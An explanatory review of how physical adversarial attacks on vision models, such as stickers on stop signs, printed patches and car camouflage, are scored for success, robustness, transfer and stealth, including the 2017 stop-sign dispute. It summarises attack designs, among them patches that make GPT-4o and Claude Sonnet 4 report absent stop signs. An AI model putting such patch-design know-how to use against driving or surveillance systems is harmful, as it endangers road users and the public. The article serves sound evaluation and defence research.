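# How physical adversarial attacks are scored on stealth, robustness and transfer, and why there is no standard measure

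## What a physical attack is and what has to be measured

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a real object, its lighting or the camera, designed to make a vision model give a wrong output. The standard example is a stop sign with an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern of limited size. Drivers can still read the sign, but the car's vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign or fails to detect it. Driver assistance, surveillance and face recognition systems use vision models, and researchers build these attacks to find out how those systems fail.

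There is no settled way to score physical attacks. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, reviewed 86 methods aimed at 15 vision tasks and found that researchers had evaluated them inconsistently, case by case, for two reasons. First, a printed or sewn object costs money to reproduce, and a second team rarely has the same printer, cloth and daylight. Second, the methods are designed for different goals, such as attack success in one paper and concealment in the next, so a single score is a fair measure of few of them.

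A physical attack uses a kind of adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives the wrong output. Let $f$ be the model and $x$ an image for which its output is correct. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, as small as possible, such that $f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$. An attacker who can edit the image file can adjust the pixels too faintly for a person to notice. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* that this assumes control over the camera or over the memory that holds the image. A physical attacker has no such control and can only alter what is in front of the camera. For example, a single patch on a stop sign has to work in every picture that any passing camera takes of it, from forty metres and from five, at noon and at dusk.

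Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried this on a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, using black and white stickers shaped to pass for graffiti. The model output the wrong label they had chosen in every photograph from a stationary test and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. No standard method existed, so they had to devise both tests themselves.

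### Where an attack can lose its effect

Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: designing the pattern, manufacturing the object that carries it, capturing that object with a camera, and feeding the captured image to the model. An attack can fail at any step.

An attacker designs a physical attack by computing it against a model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inner workings of the victim model, which is the model the attack will be tested against. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't, and often uses a surrogate, an accessible model that they hope resembles the victim. A patch can fail at this stage, before it is printed, because it exploits a quirk of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share or because it was designed for a single view. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) noted that examples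 made by the usual methods often stopped working after minor changes to the image. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which designs the attack to work on average over many simulated changes of size, angle and light. Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulation alone would miss some physical effects, so they added photographs of real signs under varied conditions.

Manufacturing also introduces errors. A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and it reproduces the others imperfectly. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next.

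When the camera then takes its picture, distance, angle, weather and dirt on the lens or the sign can all alter the image. A change too faint for the camera to register never reaches the model, so physical patches are usually visible, unlike the best attacks on image files.

At the last step, a partial effect may not count as a success. The patch may lower the model's score for "stop sign" too little to change the answer, or produce a wrong answer other than the intended one. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a baseball that they meant the model to classify as an espresso, and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The model answered "espresso" for 59 photographs, gave another wrong answer for 31 and recognised the baseball in 10. How a car responds to a wrong answer is a separate question.

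Attacks can succeed much less often on photographs than on image files, and the drop varies between attacks. *STROKE* (2026), a paper on attacks that cover about 2% of an image, reports that its method succeeded on 99% of images as files but only 46% once they were photographed. A rival method, IMPACT, fell from 85% to 52%, so STROKE went from 14 points ahead to 6 points behind. The photographs were taken under easy conditions, all from 20 centimetres with no tilt.

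*PhysPatch* (2025) shows the same drop for patches that make general-purpose image-and-text models report a stop sign where there is none. Across ten road scenes and four models, the attack worked in 15 of 40 cases as a digital file and in 8 of 40 when printed. These counts are too small to give a precise rate, but success fell for all four models.

### What a model returns, and how to count it

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each of its labels, and the label with the highest score is its prediction. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers, which received images already cropped to the sign. A detector also has to locate the sign. It returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its operator discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Detectors are open to two kinds of attack. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected,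 and an appearing attack makes the model detect an object that is not there, as in the *PhysPatch* experiment.

Deciding whether a box is right takes three conditions, which *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021) sets out: the confidence exceeds the threshold, the label is correct, and the box overlaps the true one sufficiently. Researchers measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. A common minimum is 0.5. A box that meets all three conditions is a true positive (TP), a box that does not is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a correct box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

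$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

A hypothetical detector with a threshold of 0.5 processes ten photographs, each showing one stop sign. Without patches, it outputs nine boxes, eight of them correct, so its precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and its recall is 8/10, or 0.80. These clean detection scores are the baseline for any attack score. With the patch on every sign, the detector outputs five boxes, three of them correct, so precision falls to 3/5, or 0.60, and recall to 3/10, or 0.30.

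The simplest score for the attack itself is the attack success rate (ASR), which Guesmi and colleagues define as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of successful attacks}}{\text{total number of adversarial examples}}\times 100$$

The detector missed the patched sign in seven of ten photographs, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 70%. But in two of those seven scenes, it also missed the sign without the patch. If only the eight scenes where it found the unpatched sign count as trials, the patch hid the sign in five of eight, or 62.5%. Papers differ on what they count as a trial and what they count as a success.

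The threshold matters as much. If three of the hidden signs still had boxes with a confidence of about 0.3, lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore those boxes, raising recall to 0.60 and reducing the ASR from 70% to 40% with the same patch, photographs and detector. A lower threshold usually lets in more false alarms too. As *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains, recall goes up and precision goes down.

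Mean average precision (mAP) avoids the choice of a single threshold. For one class of object, researchers vary the threshold from 0 to 1, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision (AP). The mean over all $N$ classes is the mAP:

$$\text{mAP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}AP_i$$

*Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) lists two common versions of mAP. mAP@0.50 requires an overlap of 0.50, while the stricter mAP@0.50:0.95 averages the results for required overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

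*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) calls mAP the most common measure of detectors, but it is less suited to measuring attacks. In a detector with 80 classes, a patch that took the AP for stop signs from 0.9 to 0 would lower the mAP by only about 0.01. The stricter version of mAP can also overstate an attack's effect, because the score falls if a patch merely shifts the box around a sign, even though the detector has still found the sign.

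Athalye and colleagues write the success of an attack in a form that exposes one more dependence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[C(t(x'),\,y_{adv})\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the altered object, $t$ is one set of viewing conditions drawn from a range $T$, and $C$ equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $y_{adv}$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $C$ over $T$ is the attack's success rate, so readers need to know $T$ to interpret it. For example, 90% over frontal views at noon is a different finding from 90% over all angles and hours.

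### Four qualities that pull against each other

Guesmi and colleagues name four qualities that evaluations of physical attacks commonly consider, including effectiveness and transferability. Effectiveness is how far the attack degrades the victim model's output, measured by the ASR or the fall in mAP. Transferability is how well an attack designed on one model works on others.

Physical robustness is how well the attack keeps working as distance, angle, light, printing and camera change. Measuring it takes many trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, so a single trial changes the success rate for that combination by five percentage points. Because running so many trials outdoors takes so much labour, many studies use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which researchers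 can set the camera position and the weather.

Stealth is how likely an attack is to escape people's notice or suspicion. An attack can be noticed without raising suspicion. Eykholt and colleagues put graffiti-like stickers in plain sight, on the idea that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about its gaudy patches, which a passer-by might take for art. Stealth also depends on how long the attack is visible. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that a patch on a traffic sign has to be in place beforehand and stays exposed to every road user until the attack happens. Some researchers measure stealth by asking people to rate the appearance of attacked objects, and others compute an image-quality score, which involves no human observer.

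An attacker wants all four, but the effect of patch size shows why that is difficult. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) tested patches against an object detector on eight images. No patch smaller than 60 by 60 pixels reached an ASR above 50%. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, the ASR passed 90%. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) found the same steady rise in ASR with patch size for a classifier, reaching nearly 100% at 64 by 64 pixels and above.

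*PhysPatch* measured how patch size affects both attack success and visual fidelity. As the side of the patch grew from 90 to 120 to 150 pixels, the ASR against GPT-4o rose from 33% to 36% to 42%. The FID, a computed score in which higher values mean lower visual fidelity, rose from 3.14 to 3.72 to 5.07. Larger patches helped less against Claude Sonnet 4, where the ASR rose only from 13% to 14%.

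The patch's size in the image is what counts in these tests, and for a real sign that depends on distance. A patch that fills enough of the image at five metres may be far too small at thirty. To make it work from further away, an attacker has to print it larger, which makes it easier to see from any distance.

Making an attack more physically robust also makes it more visible, even at a fixed size. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger change to survive a wider range of conditions. The average change per pixel, by their measure of colour distance, was about a hundred times greater for 3D objects seen from many viewpoints than for flat images under simpler distortions. The two sets contained different objects, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

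Making an attack transferable can also require a larger patch. To fool an unseen model reliably, in any scene and position, Brown and colleagues needed a much larger patch than other researchers had needed to fool a known model on one image. When they tested a printed patch on a phone app it wasn't designed for, it worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. This may be partly because they had not adapted the pattern for printing.

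The patch's position also affects stealth. Ji and colleagues describe an "inherent trade-off" between effectiveness and stealth, because the strongest attacks on traffic signs tend to cover the numbers or letters, where drivers look. The team instead places its patches along the edge of the sign and reports success rates of up to 90%.

That result suggests that the trade-off does not always hold. Brown and colleagues disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. In a comparison of nine methods, all with patches of at most about 1% of the image, *PhysPatch* had both the highest success rates and the best image-quality scores. Better design can thus improve both at once. For any one design, though, the attacker can still raise the success rate by enlarging the patch, so a success rate reported without the patch size, the range of views and the victim model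 is little help in judging which attack is better.

### Two meanings of "robustness"

In this literature, "robustness" can describe either the attack or the model, and the two meanings are nearly opposite. A robust patch keeps fooling the car's software, while a robust model keeps reading the sign correctly despite the patch. The subtitle of *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) refers to the robustness of machine learning against patches, but its text also calls patches "robust to affine transformations", which include shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

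Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, use "physical robustness" for an attack's ability to survive changes of environment and "transferability" for its ability to survive a change of model. Wei and colleagues, however, count success across models as part of an attack's robustness. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "digital-to-physical transferability" for a patch's ability to keep working after it is printed and photographed, which Zhang and colleagues would class as physical robustness. Before comparing figures reported under either term, a reader has to check whether the researchers changed the model or the scene in front of the camera.

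## Tests with printed objects, from the destruction rate to controlled rigs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran one of the first tests of a physical attack, using an office printer and a phone. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they altered photographs so slightly that people would see at most a little noise, and checked whether the changes still fooled a classifier after printing. They printed clean and altered versions side by side and photographed the sheets indoors, holding the phone roughly straight on. Software then used QR codes in the corners of the sheet to crop each picture out of the photograph.

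### The destruction rate

The team scored each attack by its destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after printing and photographing. Let $X_k$ be a clean image with correct label $y_k$, $X_k^{adv}$ its altered version, and $T$ the whole process of printing, photographing and cropping. $C(X,y)$ equals 1 if the model gives image $X$ the label $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $\overline{C}$ is $1-C$. Then

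$$d=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X_k,y_k)\;\overline{C(X_k^{adv},y_k)}\;C(T(X_k^{adv}),y_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X_k,y_k)\;\overline{C(X_k^{adv},y_k)}}$$

The denominator of the destruction rate is the number of images that the model classifies correctly as clean files but wrongly as altered files. The numerator is the number of those images that it classifies correctly again from the photograph. For example, if the model recognises 80 of 100 clean files and the attack fools it on 60 of those 80, the denominator is 60. If the model then recognises 15 of the 60 from the photographs, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%.

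Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images per experiment and compared three ways of computing the change. The fast method alters every pixel once, by a fixed amount. The basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the least-likely-class method takes many small steps towards the label that the model considers least likely. These are the results when no pixel could change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255:

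| Method | Wrong answers on altered files | Wrong answers on photographs of them | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 63.7% | 63.6% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 71.6% | 51.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 99.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The least-likely-class method was the strongest on digital files but the weakest on printed images. For the last column, the team kept only images on which the attack had already worked as a file, with the model at least 80% confident in its answers. An attacker would choose images in the same way, but both iterative methods did worse on the chosen images. The researchers suggest that these methods reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disrupt.

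The formula ignores how the model does on a photograph of the clean image. In the experiment with the fast method, printing and photographing alone lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 79.8%. If the photograph is too poor for the model to recognise the picture at all, the attack counts as having survived. The destruction rate also leaves out how often the attack worked to begin with. An attack that fooled the model on only two image files out of 100, and still fooled it on the printed and photographed versions of both, would have a destruction rate of zero, the best possible score.

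### Road signs at many distances and angles

A sheet of paper in front of a phone avoids the main difficulty of a road sign, which a car sees from many positions. Eykholt and colleagues built their 2017 tests around that difficulty. In the stationary test, they photographed a clean sign and an altered one from the same 15 positions and computed

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f(A(c^{d,g}))=y^*\;\wedge\; f(c^{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f(c^{d,g})=y\}}$$

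Here $c^{d,g}$ is the photograph of the clean sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, and $A(c^{d,g})$ is the matching photograph of the altered sign. The correct label is $y$, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. A position counts only if the classifier correctly classifies the clean sign photographed from there, a check the destruction rate lacks.

The 15 positions ranged from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) from the sign. Five were at 5 feet, with angles from 0° to 60°, while beyond 20 feet the team photographed the sign only from straight ahead. A poster covering the whole stop sign produced the label "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 positions, and so did a set of abstract stickers. Graffiti-style stickers succeeded in 10 of 15, or 67%. Four of their five failures came at 5 feet, and from 10 feet outwards they succeeded in nine of ten positions. The same stickers would have scored much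 higher in a test with fewer close-up positions.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In 15 photographs of a right-turn sign, the attack produced the intended label 11 times and another wrong label four times. The rate is 73% under the team's definition, which counts only the intended label, and 100% if any wrong label counts.

Even a perfect score on 15 photographs is weak evidence. If the photographs were independent random samples, an attack with a true success rate of 85% would still score 15 out of 15 about one time in eleven.

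For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and recorded while driving towards the sign along a straight track, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a car would sample its video and take a majority vote. The poster succeeded in every sampled frame, and the abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8%. Against a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the frames.

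The team had cropped all these images by hand. When they later cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in frame, the abstract stickers' success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the first classifier and from 80% to 60% on the second.

### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

That same July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They attacked the detector YOLO and photographed A4 prints of stop signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For the basic iterative method, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a majority vote over the frames would keep a car safe.

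The stationary figures rest on few images, because YOLO missed many of the clean prints too. It detected 65% of them at 0.5 metres and only 28% at 1.5 metres. The published destruction rates appear to have been calculated over only those detected prints, 65 and 28 out of 100, but the formula that Lu and colleagues took from Kurakin's team uses a different denominator. They also tested YOLO on 30 signs altered to fool a road-sign classifier. On these signs, the fast method's destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, reversing the earlier trend, but the 22% seems to come from only nine images.

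The two teams had tested quite different things:

| | Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Lu and colleagues, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Label a sign that a person has cropped out | Find the sign in a whole picture |
| Victim model | Two road-sign classifiers | YOLO |
| Design of the attack | For many photographs and simulated views | For one image at a time |
| Stationary test | Full-size signs, 1.5 to 12 metres | A4 prints, 0.5 and 1.5 metres |
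| Drive-by test | From about 76 metres, every tenth frame | Two frames per second |
| Successful attack | The attacker's chosen label | No stop sign detected |

The attacks that failed in the second column were also weak. Lu's team had not accounted for changes of view, and they acknowledged that they had wasted effort on parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs.

In October the same four researchers ran the rival team's photographs and videos through YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the clean ones. The paper gives no detection rates, because the researchers thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

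Lu and colleagues attributed this to the cropping. Cutting tightly around a sign and resizing the result to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the variation in distance and angle that the test was supposed to include. A detector has to place its own boxes and does so imprecisely, so the pattern sits differently in each box. It can also use the scene around the sign. The researchers added that an attack on a road-sign classifier is no threat in itself, since no application receives neatly cropped pictures of signs.

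The later trial with random crops confirmed the cropping argument. But Eykholt and colleagues had designed their signs against classifiers, so the October test showed only that those signs did not carry over to detectors. Nobody had yet shown whether signs designed against a detector would work, and Lu and colleagues said they were not claiming that detectors were immune.

By December, three of the four sceptics had made such signs themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) designed patterns to fool Faster R-CNN, printed them and drove past them. Two patterns fooled the detector only occasionally. A third, much more extreme pattern did better, but its success depended on the background. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected the brighter version of this sign in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for a clean sign. Against the sky, it missed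 the altered sign in all 28 distant frames, but it also missed the clean one in all 24. Close up, it detected the altered sign in 22 of 24 frames and the clean sign in 18. Without the clean counts, the 28 misses would have looked like a successful attack. The comparison is still imperfect because the clean sign was 20 inches across and the altered one was 30.

Eykholt and colleagues replied the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). They put new stickers on a real stop sign, and YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake.

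*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) criticized both demonstrations. It argued that people would also struggle to see the extreme sign against its background, and that the sticker team had shown only a short-range indoor video without disclosing its method. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues returned to testing on a grid, with distances from 5 to 40 feet and angles up to 60°. They used EOT to design signs to fool Faster R-CNN, and counted a success only when the intended label scored higher than every other. Indoors, the detector labeled one sign as a person in 87% of the photographs.

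The sticker team's full reply was Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They designed a poster and a pair of stickers against YOLO v2, then filmed the sign from 30 feet (9 metres) until it left the picture. The table gives the frames in which each detector missed the sign:

| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
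|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These results showed that a printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a detector, which settled the original question. The percentages are less reliable. Each video lasted several seconds, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 236 frames amount to far fewer than 236 independent trials. The team had dropped the clean sign from the formula and gave no count for one. The two detectors also used different confidence thresholds. YOLO v2 kept any box scoring above 0.1, while Faster R-CNN kept only those above 0.8, so a much smaller drop in confidence could make it miss the sign. The matching 86% for the poster indoors therefore does not mean that it affected both models equally.

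*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also questioned the point of the exercise, since anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car must cope with missing ones anyway.

All these models are now old, so none of the percentages describes a current detector. The experiments showed that a pattern designed for a known model can still work when printed and seen through a camera from a considerable range of views, but not how often that would happen on the road. The researchers chose the camera positions by hand, without weighting them by how often a car sees a sign from each, and worked in whatever light they had. Rendering patches onto existing photographs gives larger samples, but only tests on whole vehicles, such as commercial cars, show whether a missed sign changes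 how the car drives.

### A rig that swaps patches on a screen

Two patches are hard to compare fairly when a person wears them, because the wearer's pose, the creases in the paper and the light change between takes. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, removed these differences in the laboratory by showing patches one after another on a flat screen in front of a life-size cardboard cut-out of a celebrity. The pose, clothing, background and lighting stayed fixed, and so did the patch's position, size and orientation. They repeated the series at distances from 2 to 9 metres, at horizontal angles up to 45° to either side and vertical angles up to 20° up or down, with six cut-outs.

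They took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged it over the frames for that patch. In symbols, with $s_{f,i}$ the score of detection $i$ in frame $f$ and $F$ the number of frames,

$$S=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\max_i s_{f,i}$$

A lower $S$ means a stronger attack. The rig also has two controls, a black screen and a patch of random noise, which separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the body with a rectangle.

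Bagley and colleagues tested patches made of blocks of uniform colour, which they expected to hold up better at a distance than fine detail. On image files, the two best designs cut YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100% to 16.3% and 22.2%. AdvPatch, a well-known design from 2019, cut it to 25.0%, and random noise only to 92.2%. On the rig, both designs beat AdvPatch at most distances and angles. The team presents the rig results as curves and gives no overall figure for the size of the advantage.

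The curves also show sudden jumps in a patch's effect between one distance and the next. Distance alone explains part of the overall trend. The detector's confidence in the person fell as the camera moved back even when the screen was black or showed random noise, so a falling score at long range does not by itself show that the patch is strong.

An average detection score does not determine the rate of missed detections. Suppose one patch gives a score of 0.5 in every frame, while another gives 0.9 in half the frames and 0.1 in the rest, so both average 0.5. The second patch hides the person in half the frames whether the detection threshold is 0.4 or 0.6, but the first hides the person in every frame at 0.6 and in none at 0.4.

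The rig doesn't use a printer, so it avoids the colour errors of printing, and the team dropped the part of the design process that favours printable colours. The rig is good for ranking patches under identical conditions but poor for predicting how a printed patch will perform. Results were less encouraging in trials with real people, where both the new patch and AdvPatch failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions. The team also ran physical tests on detectors the patches had not been designed for, but judged the results not good enough to report, so the published curves show only the case most favourable to the attacker.

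### What printing costs an attack seen from the air

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare digital and printed versions of patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. One design is a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other is three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. The physical recordings total 7,351 frames of three cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park.

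The study uses one measure for files and another for prints. Both rely on the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object at all. On files, the same image exists with and without the patch, so the average objectness reduction rate (AORR) compares the scores $s_m$ and $\hat{s}_m$ for each of $M$ detections before and after. No such pairs exist outdoors, where the light and the camera move between recordings. The objectness score ratio (OSR) therefore divides $\bar{s}_{\text{patch}}$, the average score over all frames with the patch, by $\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}$, the average over all frames without it:

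$$\text{AORR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m-\hat{s}_m}{s_m}\qquad\qquad \text{OSR}=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{patch}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A strong attack has a high AORR but a low OSR. Subtracting the OSR from 1 gives the fall in the average score, which permits a rough comparison for the side street:

| Patch | Fall in score as a file | Fall in score as a print |
|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet | 54% to 73% | 66% to 80% |
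| Ground strips | 79% to 86% | 25% and 57% |

The ground strips worked better than the roof sheet in digital images but worse when printed, losing somewhere between 20 and 60 percentage points. The roof sheet showed no clear loss on the side street, although in the car park the fall it caused ranged from 79% to only 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips are sensitive to small placement errors and changes of view because they depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas the sheet moves with the roof.

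The reversal is a good reason not to pick the best attack from digital tests alone, but the evidence for it is limited. The printed strips have only two results on the side street, both for parked cars in sunshine. The caption to the physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. The physical results also lack a random pattern as a control. In the digital tests, a random sheet on the roof lowered the detector's mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, so covering the roof accounted for much of the drop in detection performance.

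Another of the study's conclusions depends on the choice of measure. Woo and Lee report, based on the AORR, that simulating rain, fog and other weather while designing a patch does not make it stronger. Their digital tests include six comparisons between patches designed with and without simulated weather. In all six, the patches designed without it were stronger by the AORR but weaker by the mAP.

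## Human ratings of how natural an attack looks

The strips that Woo and Lee laid around a parked car would puzzle most passers-by, but both of their scores for the strips measure only the detector's response. The direct way to score stealth is to ask people how natural the attack looks. An easier substitute is to compute how much the altered image differs from the original, using formulas borrowed from attacks on image files.

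### Measures of how much an image has changed

The simplest formulas are the $L_p$ norms. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$, then, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) defines it,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$, the $L_p$ norm gives the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. As $p$ grows, the largest changes dominate, and $L_\infty$ is simply the largest change to any pixel. Kurakin and colleagues set an $L_\infty$ limit by letting no pixel change by more than 16 out of 255. $L_0$ counts the changed pixels. A bright sticker covering 1% of a picture is therefore a small change by $L_0$ but a very large one by $L_\infty$.

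People do not compare images pixel by pixel. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift of a whole picture is almost invisible but produces a large $L_p$ distance. In a behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel norm fitted human perception. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used these norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

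Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) on the assumption that human vision is adapted to pick out structure. SSIM takes matching windows $x$ and $y$ from two aligned images and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

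Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a window, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Wang and colleagues distorted a picture of a boat in several ways, all with the same mean squared error. The SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform shift in brightness but 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression, which looks much worse.

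The third measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal activations:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\|_2^2$$

For each layer $l$, of height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, the formula scales the activations $\hat y$ at every position to unit length and multiplies the differences between the two images by weights $w_l$, which the researchers fitted to human judgments. It then averages the squared results over positions and adds up the layers. A higher score means a greater difference. The researchers tested such distances by showing people a small crop of a photograph with two damaged versions and asking which was closer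 to the original. People were 73.9% consistent with one another. Distances based on features from three ordinary classifiers, before any fitting, matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for both SSIM and plain pixel distance.

Results for attacks on image files conflict. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS tracked how easily people spotted an altered image, and *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) judged image-quality measures a solid replacement for $L_p$ norms. But the behavioural study of pixel norms found that SSIM and a distance between network features matched human perception no better than pixel norms did. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with 346 people's ratings of images from six attacks. No measure tracked the ratings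 reliably for all six attacks, and even the most consistent one rarely had a correlation above 0.3.

All three measures are harder to use on physical attacks because they need a clean image that matches the attacked one in everything but the attack. A simulator can render the same car from the same position with and without the attack. Woo and Lee had no such pairs outdoors, and a score computed without them reflects differences in the weather as well as the attack.

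Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would not capture the stealth of a physical patch, because people can usually see the patch and its stealth depends on whether it seems to belong there. An advertisement can cover a taxi door completely without arousing suspicion. Worn road signs are also an ordinary sight, and *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates this natural damage. The SSIM between attacked and clean signs fell as the attack grew stronger, but 32 people rated the damaged signs almost as realistic as real ones.

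### Twenty claims of stealth

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed that their attack was natural or stealthy, and the team counted 11 of those that included no experiment to support the claim. The number may be higher, because the team's table lists no evaluation for 14 of the 20, including the graffiti-style stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. Such claims became more common, from 7 of 22 papers before 2020 to 13 of 26 from 2020 on.

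Only five of the papers tested people, and each set a different task. AdvCam asked whether an image looked natural, yes or no, while DAS asked for a score from 1 to 10. Another paper had people rank patches, and a fourth had them pick the most natural one. MeshAdv asked only what the object was. The results can't be put on one scale because the questions were so different.

### The PAN dataset

To give all attacks the same test, Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which contains 2,688 images of cars rendered in the CARLA simulator. It covers five attacks that change a car's surface (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS) and two harmless baselines, a plain car and a car with decorative paintwork. The painted car is a useful control because several attacks are meant to pass for paintwork. Each of the seven versions appears against two backgrounds, by day and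 by night, from eight horizontal angles, at four downward camera angles and at distances of 5, 8 and 10 metres.

The raters were 126 people from a university campus. They viewed each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The screen then went dark, and they rated the image by pressing a key from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Each person rated 320 images, and each image received 15 ratings. At least ten ratings per image remained after the team discarded careless and inconsistent ones. An image's naturalness score is the average of the remaining ratings.

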